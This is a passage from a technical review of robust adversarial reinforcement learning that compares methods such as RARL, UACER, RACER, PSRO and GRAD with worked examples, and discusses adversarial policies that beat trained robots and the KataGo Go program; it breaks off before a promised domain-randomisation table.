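d      = distance between the protagonist's action and the adversary's
ε_new  = ε + c·sign(d̄ − d)·σ(|d̄ − d|)        with d̄ a moving average of d
```

Here c is a small constant and σ converts the gap into a step size. Liu and colleagues write that they weaken the attack when the two actions are close, but their formula strengthens it, since a small d makes the sign positive and raises ε. The formula may be more sensible than their description. The adversary shifts the command by ε·d, so raising ε when d is small and lowering it when d is large keeps the shift at a similar size.

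In either form, the rule measures the distance between the actions, not the harm the attack does. A small change in torque can topple a robot landing on one foot, while a large one may do nothing to a robot standing still. Liu and colleagues report that A2P outperformed SAC when they altered the simulator. They also prove that the value estimates converge for any fixed policy and any ε between 0 and 1, but the proof does not establish whether two policies converge when both are learning.

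### Limiting the damage per unit of disturbance

A dissipation inequality gives the same kind of bound as H-infinity control, but one step at a time. Let d be the disturbance at a step, e the error the engineer wants to keep small, and V(x) a non-negative number for each state x that acts like stored energy. The system satisfies the inequality if at every step

```
V(next x) − V(x)  ≤  b²·‖d‖² − ‖e‖²
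```

When the steps of an episode are added together, the intermediate values of V cancel, which leaves

```
total of ‖e‖²  ≤  b²·(total of ‖d‖²) + V(starting x)
```

The system therefore never amplifies disturbances by more than b, apart from an allowance for the starting state. Because the inequality applies to single steps, a learner can check it on stored data.

*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) turns a similar inequality into a training rule. A critic learns V, and the protagonist is penalised when V rises by more than the disturbance can account for. The adversary maximises the cost minus η²·‖w‖, where w is its disturbance, so it is penalised directly for the size of the disturbance. An engineer has to choose η. If η is too low, the adversary applies the largest disturbance it can, and if η is too high, it applies almost none.

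Zhai and colleagues derived constraints of this kind for reinforcement learning and applied them during adversarial training. They report that their policies withstood stronger adversaries in simulation, and that one trained entirely in simulation flew a real quadcopter better than a conventional PID controller did. There is no direct comparison with QARL because Reddi and colleagues excluded the method, saying it needs more knowledge of the system than they assume.

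A penalty in the training objective also doesn't prove that the inequality holds in states the learner never visited. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses this by restricting states and disturbances to bounded sets, on which a verification program can check the inequality. The certificate applies only within those sets.

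Lee and Lee wanted to restrain the adversary without having to choose a penalty like η. In their method, the players compete over a ratio, the total cost divided by the total squared disturbance. Taking the logarithm gives the gradients

```
protagonist:  ∇cost / cost
adversary:    ∇cost / cost − ∇disturbance / disturbance
```

The protagonist moves in the same direction as before, but its step is rescaled. The adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance does.

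This restrains the adversary more than it may seem. Suppose a disturbance of size s produces a cost of A + B·s², where A is the cost without any disturbance. The ratio of cost to s² is then A/s² + B, which grows as s shrinks, so the adversary would stop pushing. The method avoids this partly because it adds 1 to both denominators. In this example, the adversary then pushes harder if B is greater than A + 1 and more gently if B is smaller. The cost jumps when the agent falls, so an adversary that can cause a fall still has a reason to push.

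The results fit this account. In the test on a cart with two linked poles, a fall ends the episode and adds 10 to the cost. Under a constant force of 4, the ratio method's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best of the six baselines. The ratio method's protagonist fell in 8% of episodes, compared with at least 54% for RARL and the other four methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's limit in training, the average cost was 7.29 for the ratio method and 8.01 for RARL, and the ratio method's protagonist fell in 78% of episodes.

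On a single pole, where falls didn't end the episode, the ratio method had a higher average cost than RARL both without a force (1.91 against 0.59) and at a force of 6 (34.14 against 28.48). Over 20 seeds, neither difference can be distinguished from chance. Lee and Lee tested with constant forces and changed masses but never trained a new adversary against the finished policies, so the worst case is unknown. Their method also updated both players at every step, whereas their RARL baseline alternated in blocks of ten episodes, so the ratio may not explain the whole difference between the methods.

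### Why two noisy critics aim too low

SAC guards against overrated actions by using the lower of its two critics' estimates, but the lower of two noisy estimates is itself biased. Suppose both critics are right on average about a true value μ, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. For any two numbers a and b,

```
min(a, b)      =  (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2
E[min(a, b)]   =  μ − σ/√π  ≈  μ − 0.56σ
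```

because the average gap between the two estimates is 2σ/√π.

The bias builds up because each target includes the estimate for the next state. If σ is the same everywhere, the errors are independent across steps and γ is 0.99, the final estimate is too low by 0.99 × 0.56σ / 0.01, or about 56σ. The bias can also change which action looks best, because it is larger for actions on which the critics' estimates differ more. Suppose a safe action is worth 10 with σ = 0.5, and a less familiar one is worth 11 with σ = 3. The expected minimums are 9.7 and 9.3, so the protagonist prefers the worse action.

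An adversary could make this problem worse, since a new attack creates situations the critics have had little training on. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why adversarial training is unstable in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They measured the disagreement between critics under QARL and under their own method, but not in training without an adversary, so they don't show that the adversary causes the disagreement. The downward bias can also be useful, because it offsets the actor's tendency to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

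### Five critics and a bonus for disagreement

UACER, the 2025 method of Wu and colleagues, gives each player five critics and replaces the minimum with

```
estimate  =  mean of the five + β(n)·(their standard deviation)
β(n)      =  0.85·exp(−3n/N) + 0.15
```

where n is the current round and N is the total number of rounds. The estimate is optimistic, because disagreement now raises an action's value. The coefficient β falls from 1 at the start to 0.34 halfway through and 0.19 at the end. The adversary uses the same formula with the reward reversed, so both players try out actions whose effects are uncertain.

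Averaging reduces noise only if the critics make different errors. The average of five independent critics has a fifth of the variance of a single critic, but if the correlation between any two critics' errors is 0.5, it has three fifths. Wu and colleagues encourage variety by giving each critic random starting weights and randomly chosen activation functions. But all five learn from the same stored experience and the same targets. When the adversary switches to a new attack, they may all be wrong in the same way, and the standard deviation of their estimates will not reflect the error.

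According to a theorem in the paper, the average error of the estimate falls to at most 0.15σ as training continues, where 0.15 is the constant in β and σ is the critics' standard deviation. The theorem assumes that every critic is unbiased, which is the hardest condition to meet against a changing opponent, and the optimistic bonus in the targets makes it harder. The proof also treats the mean of the critics as exact, which would require infinitely many independent critics. With five independent, unbiased critics and normal errors, the mean alone is off by about 0.36σ on average, so the stated limit is wrong even under the theorem's own assumptions. Also, β ends at 0.19 however many rounds there are, and never reaches 0.15.

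The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Wu and colleagues ran five seeds on each of four tasks and used the retrained-adversary test. On Hopper-Hop, UACER scored 96.6 and the best competing method scored 15.2. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, UACER scored 334.8 ± 6.9 and QARL scored 111.4 ± 189.5. QARL's large spread suggests that most of its runs scored almost nothing, while every UACER run learned the task.

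Replacing the optimistic estimate with the minimum worsened results on every task, and did more harm than removing any other part of the method. This was a harsh test of using the minimum, though, because it took the lowest of all five critics. Under the assumptions above, the expected minimum of five estimates is μ − 1.16σ, about twice the bias of SAC's pair. UACER also chose five critics after trying between 2 and 10 on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop, then reported results on the same two tasks, which may slightly overstate its performance.

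Training with UACER wasn't steadier on every task. On Cheetah-Run, its average drop in return between tests was 7.7%, larger than for SAC without an adversary and for three of the four adversarial baselines.

### An adversary that pays for risk

RACER, the 2026 method, changes both the adversary's goal and the critics' training. It gives the adversary the reward

```
r_adversary = −(r_protagonist + R(s))
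```

where R(s) is a risk score that rises when the state passes certain thresholds. On Walker-Run, the score rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans away from upright, or moves faster than 2. Wu and colleagues set these thresholds by hand for each robot. Their aim is to stop the adversary from repeatedly knocking over a protagonist that is already in trouble, since it learns little from lying on the ground.

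The two rewards now add up to −R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum and the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.9 per step and a fallen one earns nothing. In RARL, the adversary's reward rises from −0.9 to 0 when the robot falls. If a walking robot has a risk score of 0 and a fallen one has a score of 1.2, the adversary's reward instead drops from −0.9 to −1.2, so it earns more by keeping the robot upright.

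Shi and colleagues had made the opposite change, rewarding their adversary for causing falls. They were attacking controllers that could already walk and wanted to find the worst weaknesses. RACER trains both players from scratch, so falls are common anyway. The speed threshold is harder to explain, because Walker-Run rewards running, and penalizing the adversary when the robot moves fast gives it an extra incentive to slow the robot down.

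To reduce disagreement between SAC's two critics, RACER adds a consistency penalty to their training loss:

```
λ·(q₀ − q₁)² / (4·S)
```

Here q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average magnitude and λ is 0.0001. (A tiny constant added to S prevents division by zero.) But training both critics toward the same target y already penalises disagreement, as the ordinary loss shows when it is rearranged:

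```
(q₀ − y)² + (q₁ − y)²  =  2·((q₀ + q₁)/2 − y)² + (q₀ − q₁)²/2
```

If S is 1, the added penalty has a weight of 0.000025, which is 20,000 times smaller than the last term's weight of 1/2. This weight shrinks further as the estimates grow, so the penalty, as printed, should hardly affect training.

The tests of different values of λ fit this. Across a range of altered physics, the average return on Walker-Run was 213.6 with no penalty, 238.5 at λ = 0.00001, 263.5 at 0.0001, 205.2 at 0.001 and 216.2 at 0.01. Increasing λ tenfold from its best setting gave a worse result than no penalty on all four tasks. The standard deviations on Walker-Run are around 50 with five seeds per setting, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

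### Reading the two sets of results together

UACER and RACER come from the same research group and share two tasks. The table shows the return of each frozen policy against a newly trained adversary, except for SAC.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, tested without an adversary | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 |
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| CAT | 229.1 ± 23.9 | 192.5 ± 14.1 |
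| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |

The figures for RARL, CAT and QARL are the same in both papers to the last decimal place, so the second paper did not independently replicate the baselines, and QARL's failure to beat RARL on Walker-Run counts as only one result. Wu and colleagues don't compare RACER with UACER, although the shared baselines make this easy. The older method scored higher on both tasks, clearly on Walker-Run and by a negligible amount on Cheetah-Run.

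The 2025 paper calls the ± figures standard errors, while the 2026 paper calls the same figures standard deviations. They must be standard deviations, because some are larger than the mean, such as QARL's 111.4 ± 189.5 on the cart-pole task. When returns can't be negative, a standard error can't exceed the mean, and it equals the mean only if one run earns everything.

On Walker-Run, UACER beat RARL by 84 points, which is 3.7 times the standard error of the difference. On Cheetah-Run, it beat QARL by 20 points, less than one standard error. RACER's lead over the best baseline was at most about 1.4 standard errors on any of its four tasks. On one of these, a cart-pole balancing task, RACER, QARL, RARL and SAC all scored about 498, which left almost no room for improvement.

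These reruns also give little support to QARL's advantage over RARL. On the four tasks in the UACER experiments, QARL scored slightly higher on two and slightly lower on the other two, always within the noise. With only five seeds on four tasks, the reruns can't refute Reddi and colleagues' results from ten seeds on 15 tasks, and they also used a different threshold ξ for Cheetah (40 instead of 10). But they suggest that QARL's benefit under attack is small or limited to certain tasks.

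The SAC row is the weakest part of the comparison. Wu and colleagues say that SAC has no adversarial result because it has no adversary, but anyone can freeze an SAC policy and train an adversary against it, as Reddi and colleagues did. Without that test, the table can't show that adversarial training made the policies more resistant to attack.

On Walker-Run, RARL under attack earned almost as much as SAC did with no attack, so either RARL had become very robust or the new adversary was weak. UACER under attack earned 81 points more than SAC did with no attack. Resistance to attack can't explain that by itself, so UACER's critics probably also helped the protagonist learn to run. Wu and colleagues found that the same critics improved RARL too, but they didn't test them in SAC without an adversary. That test would show whether the five critics solve a problem that the adversary creates or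 improve SAC even without one.

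## Is one adversary enough?

A protagonist trained against one adversary at a time can learn to withstand that adversary and little else. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues describe a robot that has to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north, and it may become unstable when the wind stops.

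Making the adversary random doesn't solve this, because the usual policy network draws a fresh random force at every step. These forces roughly cancel out, so the robot never learns to handle a strong wind that blows steadily from either side.

An adversary that keeps learning may produce both winds, but the protagonist can forget how to handle the first while it practises against the second. In rock-paper-scissors, this can go on forever. Suppose the protagonist starts with rock and the players take turns to learn the best response to each other's latest move. The adversary switches to paper, the protagonist to scissors, the adversary to rock, the protagonist to paper, the adversary to scissors, and the protagonist back to rock. The protagonist beats the current adversary after each of its three updates, but ends up with the policy it started with. Every response was exact, so the cycle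 isn't due to step size or poor gradients.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of overfitting by training pairs of players from different random seeds and then swapping partners. They used a laser-tag game in which a player scores by hitting the other with a beam. When players were paired with strangers instead of their training partners, their combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest. The game isn't zero-sum, because a player loses no points when hit, so the drop shows that the players had adapted to one partner, but not that the strangers were exploiting them.

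### Training against the past

In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, each player responds to the average of all its opponent's past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium. But every past policy has the same weight, so many of the stored policies are duplicates. In the game of strides and pushes, the equilibrium protagonist takes the long stride a quarter of the time, which requires at least four stored policies, three of them identical.

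The double oracle algorithm keeps one copy of each policy and calculates its weight. McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised it in 2003 for robust planning in MDPs, according to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of its successors.

```
store one policy for each player
repeat:
    fill in the payoff table for the stored policies
    solve this small game, giving a mixture for each player
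    find each player's best response to the other's mixture,
        searching all policies, stored or not
    stop if neither response improves on the mixtures
    otherwise add the new responses to the store
```

To see it work, add a shuffling gait and a downward push to the game of strides and pushes.

| | Push from behind | Push from the front | Push downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 3 | 0 | 1 |
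| Short stride | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shuffle | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the store starts with the long stride and the push from behind.

- **Round 1.** The small game has one cell, with a payoff of 3. The protagonist already has its best response to a push from behind. The adversary's best response to the long stride is a push from the front, which cuts the payoff to 0, so that push joins the store.
- **Round 2.** The small game is now the long stride against two pushes, and the adversary chooses the front. The protagonist's best response is the short stride, which earns 2 and joins the store.

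The small game is now the original two-by-two game, with mixtures of (1/4, 3/4) and (1/2, 1/2) and a value of 1.5. Shuffling would earn only 1 against the adversary's mixture, and a downward push would concede 2.5 against the protagonist's mixture. Neither player can gain by switching, so the algorithm stops at an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm had to store only four of the nine payoffs, although its search for best responses had to consider the other five.

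The protagonist can get worse as strategies are added to the store. If the store starts with the short stride and the push from behind, the protagonist is guaranteed at least 1. Round 1 adds the long stride, and the solution of the small game is then to use it every time, which guarantees nothing. A variant called anytime PSRO avoids this by choosing the mixture of stored strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff against any possible opponent. Here it would mix the two strides and guarantee 1.5 in round 1.

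Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method extends double oracle to games too large for exact calculation. It uses deep reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to a weighted mix of stored opponents, and it estimates payoffs from simulated episodes. The weights can be set by any rule. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent produces the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, while equal weights give fictitious play and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every stored policy a minimum probability so that new responses would not overfit to one equilibrium.

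They trained a parallel approximation of PSRO with ten levels of policies on the laser-tag maps. With the whole mixture of stored networks, the loss from playing an unfamiliar opponent fell from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. On the largest map, five levels did almost as well as ten. The top-level policy alone lost 15% on the smallest map, 27% on the middle one and 12% on the largest. The mixture was clearly better on the smallest and middle maps and slightly worse on the largest.

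In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, PSRO at first reduced exploitability faster than a neural version of fictitious play, but then levelled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious play learned a more accurate mixture for rarely reached situations because its network averages behaviour state by state, whereas PSRO mixes only whole policies. However, PSRO earned more against fixed opponents.

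### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues tried a simpler approach, which they call RAP. They start n adversaries with different random weights and draw one at random for each episode. The protagonist learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from its own. The objective is

```
max over μ, min over ν₁, …, νₙ, of the average of J(μ, νᵢ)
```

In theory, training against a population of adversaries is no different from training against one. Each adversary minimises its own term in the average, so if they all found a best response, the average would equal the return against a single best response. The population can help only by changing how training proceeds. Different adversaries may get stuck on different attacks, and when two attacks are equally harmful, the protagonist can meet both in the same batch. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical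 explanation for the benefit. They also ask whether one adversary would do as well if it received a random number as an extra input, but they did not test this.

Their adversaries add at most 0.25 to each motor command, while the protagonist's commands range from −1 to 1. They trained ten seeds per setting with PPO, keeping the total number of simulated steps the same for every population size. They chose the training settings using one set of altered masses and frictions, then tested on eight new combinations of friction across the robot's body parts. The table shows the average return on those eight tests.

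| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Random masses and frictions | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

The population helped most on Hopper, where three adversaries raised the return by 75% over one. On Ant, three adversaries raised it by only 2%, and five did not raise it at all. In a further Hopper test with up to eleven adversaries, the return peaked at three and then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary gets too little data when there are many.

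Random physics did at least as well on two of the three robots. It failed on HalfCheetah because of the range chosen for the friction multiplier. With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the policy did well at low friction and badly on average. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, random physics gave the most robust policy. The main advantage of a population is therefore that researchers don't have to choose such a range, though they still have to choose the limit on the adversaries' actions.

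They also tested each protagonist against adversaries trained with other random seeds. Protagonists trained with one adversary earned high returns against their own and far lower returns against the others, while those trained with three did well against nearly all. This is strong evidence that training with a single adversary leaves weaknesses. The test shows less clearly that training with three removes them, because each of the three had only about a third of the training data and may have been less dangerous. Also, none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the protagonist it faced, as it would have in a retrained-adversary test.

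### Disturbances that persist over time

Most of the adversaries described so far can reverse a full-strength disturbance from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on how fast the disturbance p may change:

```
size of p_t ≤ ε        and        size of (p_t+1 − p_t) ≤ ε̄
```

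They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so going from a full push one way to a full push the other takes ten steps. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the extra limit has no effect.

Their method, GRAD, applies PSRO to this game. It keeps a set of protagonists and a set of adversaries, and solves the game between them to get a mixture over each set. It then uses PPO to train a new member of each set against opponents drawn from the other set's mixture. The protagonists have recurrent networks, whose memory helps because the last disturbance limits the next one.

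Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with adversaries that distorted the readings, the actions or both. The baselines for distorted readings were alternating training against PA-AD, with and without the limit on change, and WocaR, which estimates the worst case without training an adversary. The baselines for distorted actions included Tessler and colleagues' two methods. Liang and colleagues trained ten seeds per method, attacked each policy with newly trained adversaries, and reported the seed with median robustness.

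When attacks on the readings could change only by a limited amount between steps, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. For attacks on Humanoid's actions, its lead was 40% with this limit and 17% without it. The next table comes from a variant in which the adversary must keep each disturbance close to the average of its last ten.

| Task | Alternating training with PA-AD | WocaR | GRAD |
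|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 |
| Walker2d | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 |
| Ant | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 |
| Humanoid | 1573 | 2017 | 2736 |

GRAD leads on every task, by 5% on HalfCheetah and 36% on Humanoid, but it also trained for longer. Liang and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the alternating baselines had between 2 and 10 million. Some of the lead may come from the extra training, and only a comparison at the same number of steps could separate this from the effect of the population.

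The policies were less robust to some changes in the robot itself. When Liang and colleagues restricted the range of one of HalfCheetah's motors, GRAD's return fell from 6047 to 1369. The best baseline in that test, a robust actor-critic method, scored 1143.

Liang and colleagues also found that slowly changing disturbances could do more damage than unrestricted ones, and that attacks on WocaR became weaker as they relaxed the limit on change. This casts doubt on the attacks, because an ideal adversary can't become weaker when it has more options, since it could repeat its earlier attack. The unrestricted adversaries must therefore have missed stronger attacks. Liang and colleagues argue that the limit helps the adversary by narrowing its search.

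### Leagues of opponents

The best-known large population is in AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinitsky and colleagues describe its "exploiter" agents, which train specifically against the main program to keep it from settling into exploitable strategies. Training therefore includes something like a retrained-adversary test, and the main program can practice defending each weakness an exploiter finds. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues count AlphaStar among the algorithms inspired by PSRO and write that it convincingly outperformed human experts.

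AlphaStar is good evidence that populations can work in very large games. It is weaker evidence for robotics, where the adversary may have a much easier task than the robot.

### What does a larger population cost?

RAP adds no simulated steps, but each round of PSRO requires a new training run for each player. Each round also enlarges the payoff table. If each side has K policies, adding one to each side creates 2K + 1 new cells. At 100 episodes of 1,000 steps per cell, filling a ten-by-ten table takes 10 million steps, as many as GRAD's training on Hopper. Liang and colleagues report about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the smaller robots and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

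Nobody can say in advance how many rounds a game needs. Rock-paper-scissors needs all three moves, because its equilibrium uses all three. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that set the weights using only payoffs between stored policies. It proves that for any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N policies per player in which the method either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses a single policy.

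GRAD's convergence proof relies on the same exhaustive search. Any round that doesn't end at an approximate equilibrium must add a new deterministic policy, and a problem with finitely many steps and actions has only finitely many such policies. Ten states and three actions already give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The proof doesn't cover the robots in the experiments, whose actions are continuous.

Approximate best responses add a further error. Suppose each learned response earns at most ε/4 less than the true best response, and the two learned responses together gain less than ε/2 over the current mixtures. The true best responses then gain less than

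```
ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε
```

The first condition is hard to check for neural networks. If training fails to find an attack, PSRO may stop early and report an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed in each round by collecting one set under the current mixtures and training every player's new response on it. However, this set may not contain the actions a good response needs. In the first round of the worked example, every episode would show a long stride against a push from behind, so the adversary could never learn to push from the front. The paper's remedies include adding deliberate exploration while collecting the data and training some responses in the ordinary way. In Leduc poker, targeted exploration gave the best balance between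 accuracy and efficiency.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead choose each addition more carefully. Their method, Global PSRO, trains one network to produce several candidate responses, then estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each candidate. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent found during that check. On a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, with four runs per method, the estimated exploitability of its best mixture was 0.160 after 38 million steps and 0.046 after 154 million, when PSRO with equilibrium weights was still at 0.193. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the advantage in the smaller games. All the tests used card and dice games, so it is unclear whether the extra checking would be worthwhile when each response is a policy for making a robot walk.

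## How robust are the trained policies when tested independently?

Researchers test a trained policy in three main ways. The first is to change the simulator's physics, for instance by making the robot heavier, and run the policy with no adversary. The second is to run it against the adversary it trained with. The third, a retrained-adversary test, is to freeze the policy and train a new adversary to defeat it.

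A policy can do well on one test and badly on another. In the game of strides and pushes, a protagonist that always takes the short stride earns 2 if its training adversary always pushes from the front, but only 1 once a new adversary learns to push from behind. A test with changed physics, such as a heavier torso, might reveal nothing because the change isn't chosen to exploit the robot's weak points. That test is still useful if the engineers expect modelling errors and no attacker.

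The retrained-adversary test is the strictest of the three, but only if the new adversary trains well. If a partly trained adversary pushes from behind a fifth of the time, the short stride earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. The equilibrium mixture of strides earns 1.5 against any adversary, so this test ranks the two policies in the wrong order. An imperfect adversary can only overstate the worst-case return, and it does so most for policies whose weaknesses are hard to find. Adversarial training probably removes the easily found weaknesses first, so a weak test may favour policies trained this way.

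Evaluators can train several test adversaries from different random seeds and keep the most harmful one, which brings the result closer to the true worst case.

### Opponents that win without playing well

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran retrained-adversary tests on simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete. Each robot had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, used PPO to train five new opponents from different seeds, and kept the best. Each new opponent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the frozen player.

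In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The original blocker won 47% of games, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The runner then lost more often to the original blocker but beat the new one in 99% of games, so the new blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

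Unfamiliar behaviour was not enough to beat the runner. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against it, so a tester who used only random opponents would have thought it safe. Such opponents also won less than 1% of games in sumo wrestling, but they won 30 to 50% in a penalty shootout.

The runner and the original blocker may have reached a local equilibrium, where neither can gain from a small change to its own strategy. The new blocker started from random parameters, so it could find a strategy far from the original one. A test that only continues training the original blocker might miss such strategies.

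Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against only the new blocker. That blocker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the original. Training against both blockers worked better, as AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also describes. The runner remained robust to the new blocker, and the original blocker won 57% of games, up from just under half.

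When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new blockers won at least as often as the first one had. However, they won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so retraining seems to have fixed one weakness and left another. The new blockers also beat the original runner, so retraining had not created the second weakness.

### Retraining against a stronger attack

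Gleave and colleagues' adversary learned only to raise its own reward. In many games the two players' rewards don't add up to zero, for example because a draw penalises both players. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained an adversary to maximise the difference between its own return and its opponent's. In the strategy game StarCraft II, this adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the earlier method.

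The new goal also exposed a weakness that the earlier tests had missed. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries rarely won at sumo between four-legged robots, and suggested that the victims were safer because the adversary controlled fewer of the numbers the victims observed (15, against 24 for humanoids). Guo and colleagues' adversary rarely won either, but it stopped its opponent from winning in about 88% of games by exploiting a rule that counts some falls as draws. The earlier training did not encourage this tactic, because it gave the adversary a negative reward for draws as well as losses.

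Guo and colleagues retrained two copies of each victim, one against the earlier attack and one against their own. The table shows how often each copy won or drew.

| Game | Retrained on earlier attack, facing it | Retrained on earlier attack, facing stronger one | Retrained on stronger attack, facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 73% | 35% | 68% |
| Runner and blocker | 91% | 86% | 93% |
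| Sumo, humanoids | 80% | 71% | 90% |
| Sumo, four-legged | 93% | 91% | 98% |
| StarCraft II | 87% | 4% | 89% |

In StarCraft II, a tester who used only the earlier attack would have reported that retraining worked. Even the results in the last column may overstate the retrained victims' robustness, because the adversaries had trained against the original victims. Guo and colleagues mixed normal episodes with adversarial ones during retraining, and no victim's win rate against regular opponents fell by more than one percentage point.

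### Go programs that beat professionals and lose to weak players

The robots in these games played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have come from lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo uses a neural network to guide a search through future moves, and a larger search makes it stronger. The adversary could only make legal moves, but during training it could query a frozen copy of the network to predict KataGo's replies.

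The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule that hardly affected KataGo's strength, then trained another adversary. The new adversary found an unrelated weakness, KataGo's failure to protect a type of large ring-shaped group. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

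Both adversaries lose to amateurs. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was therefore a poor guide to its worst case.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started some of KataGo's practice games from hand-written examples of the ring attack. For the second, the team ran nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the updated KataGo. For the third, they trained a separate Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

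| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

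The first adversary in the table used a new trick, and all the others used variations of the ring attack. After Tseng and colleagues found the attacks on the December version, the developer added examples of them to KataGo's training, but the May version still lost to another variation.

The second defence, which is close to RARL with very long turns, failed because KataGo did not learn to counter the attack in general. It had to learn each variation separately, even though the variations look almost the same to a human player and are no harder to answer. Unlike best responses in rock-paper-scissors, which cycle, each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary when given a modest amount of search, because its training data still contained games against all of them.

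These experiments also show that a poor test adversary can make a policy look more robust than it is. One adversary won 81% of games against the final version when that version searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096, which suggested that deeper search made the program almost safe. Another adversary, trained for longer, won 42% even when the program searched 65,536 positions. Similarly, three intermediate versions had looked robust against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the last adversary of the series beat all three.

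In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo to resist them. But the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, including KataGo's original training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require ways to find attacks with less computing.

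Robots may be easier to defend than Go programs, because their designers can tightly limit what the adversary can do, whereas a Go adversary can play any legal move in a game with an enormous number of positions. Shi and colleagues' retrained controller for rough terrain withstood newly trained adversaries. Retraining can therefore work against a limited adversary, though this result covers only the adversaries they tested.

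### Should engineers randomise the simulator instead?

Domain randomisation trains a policy without an adversary. At the start of each episode, the program draws physical settings such as masses and frictions at random from ranges the engineer chose. This avoids the problems of training two competing learners, but training may include few of the most harmful combinations of these settings.

Lee and Lee compared the two approaches with 20 seeds and 100,000 training steps per method. The table gives the average cost of balancing a single pole on a cart, where lower is better.

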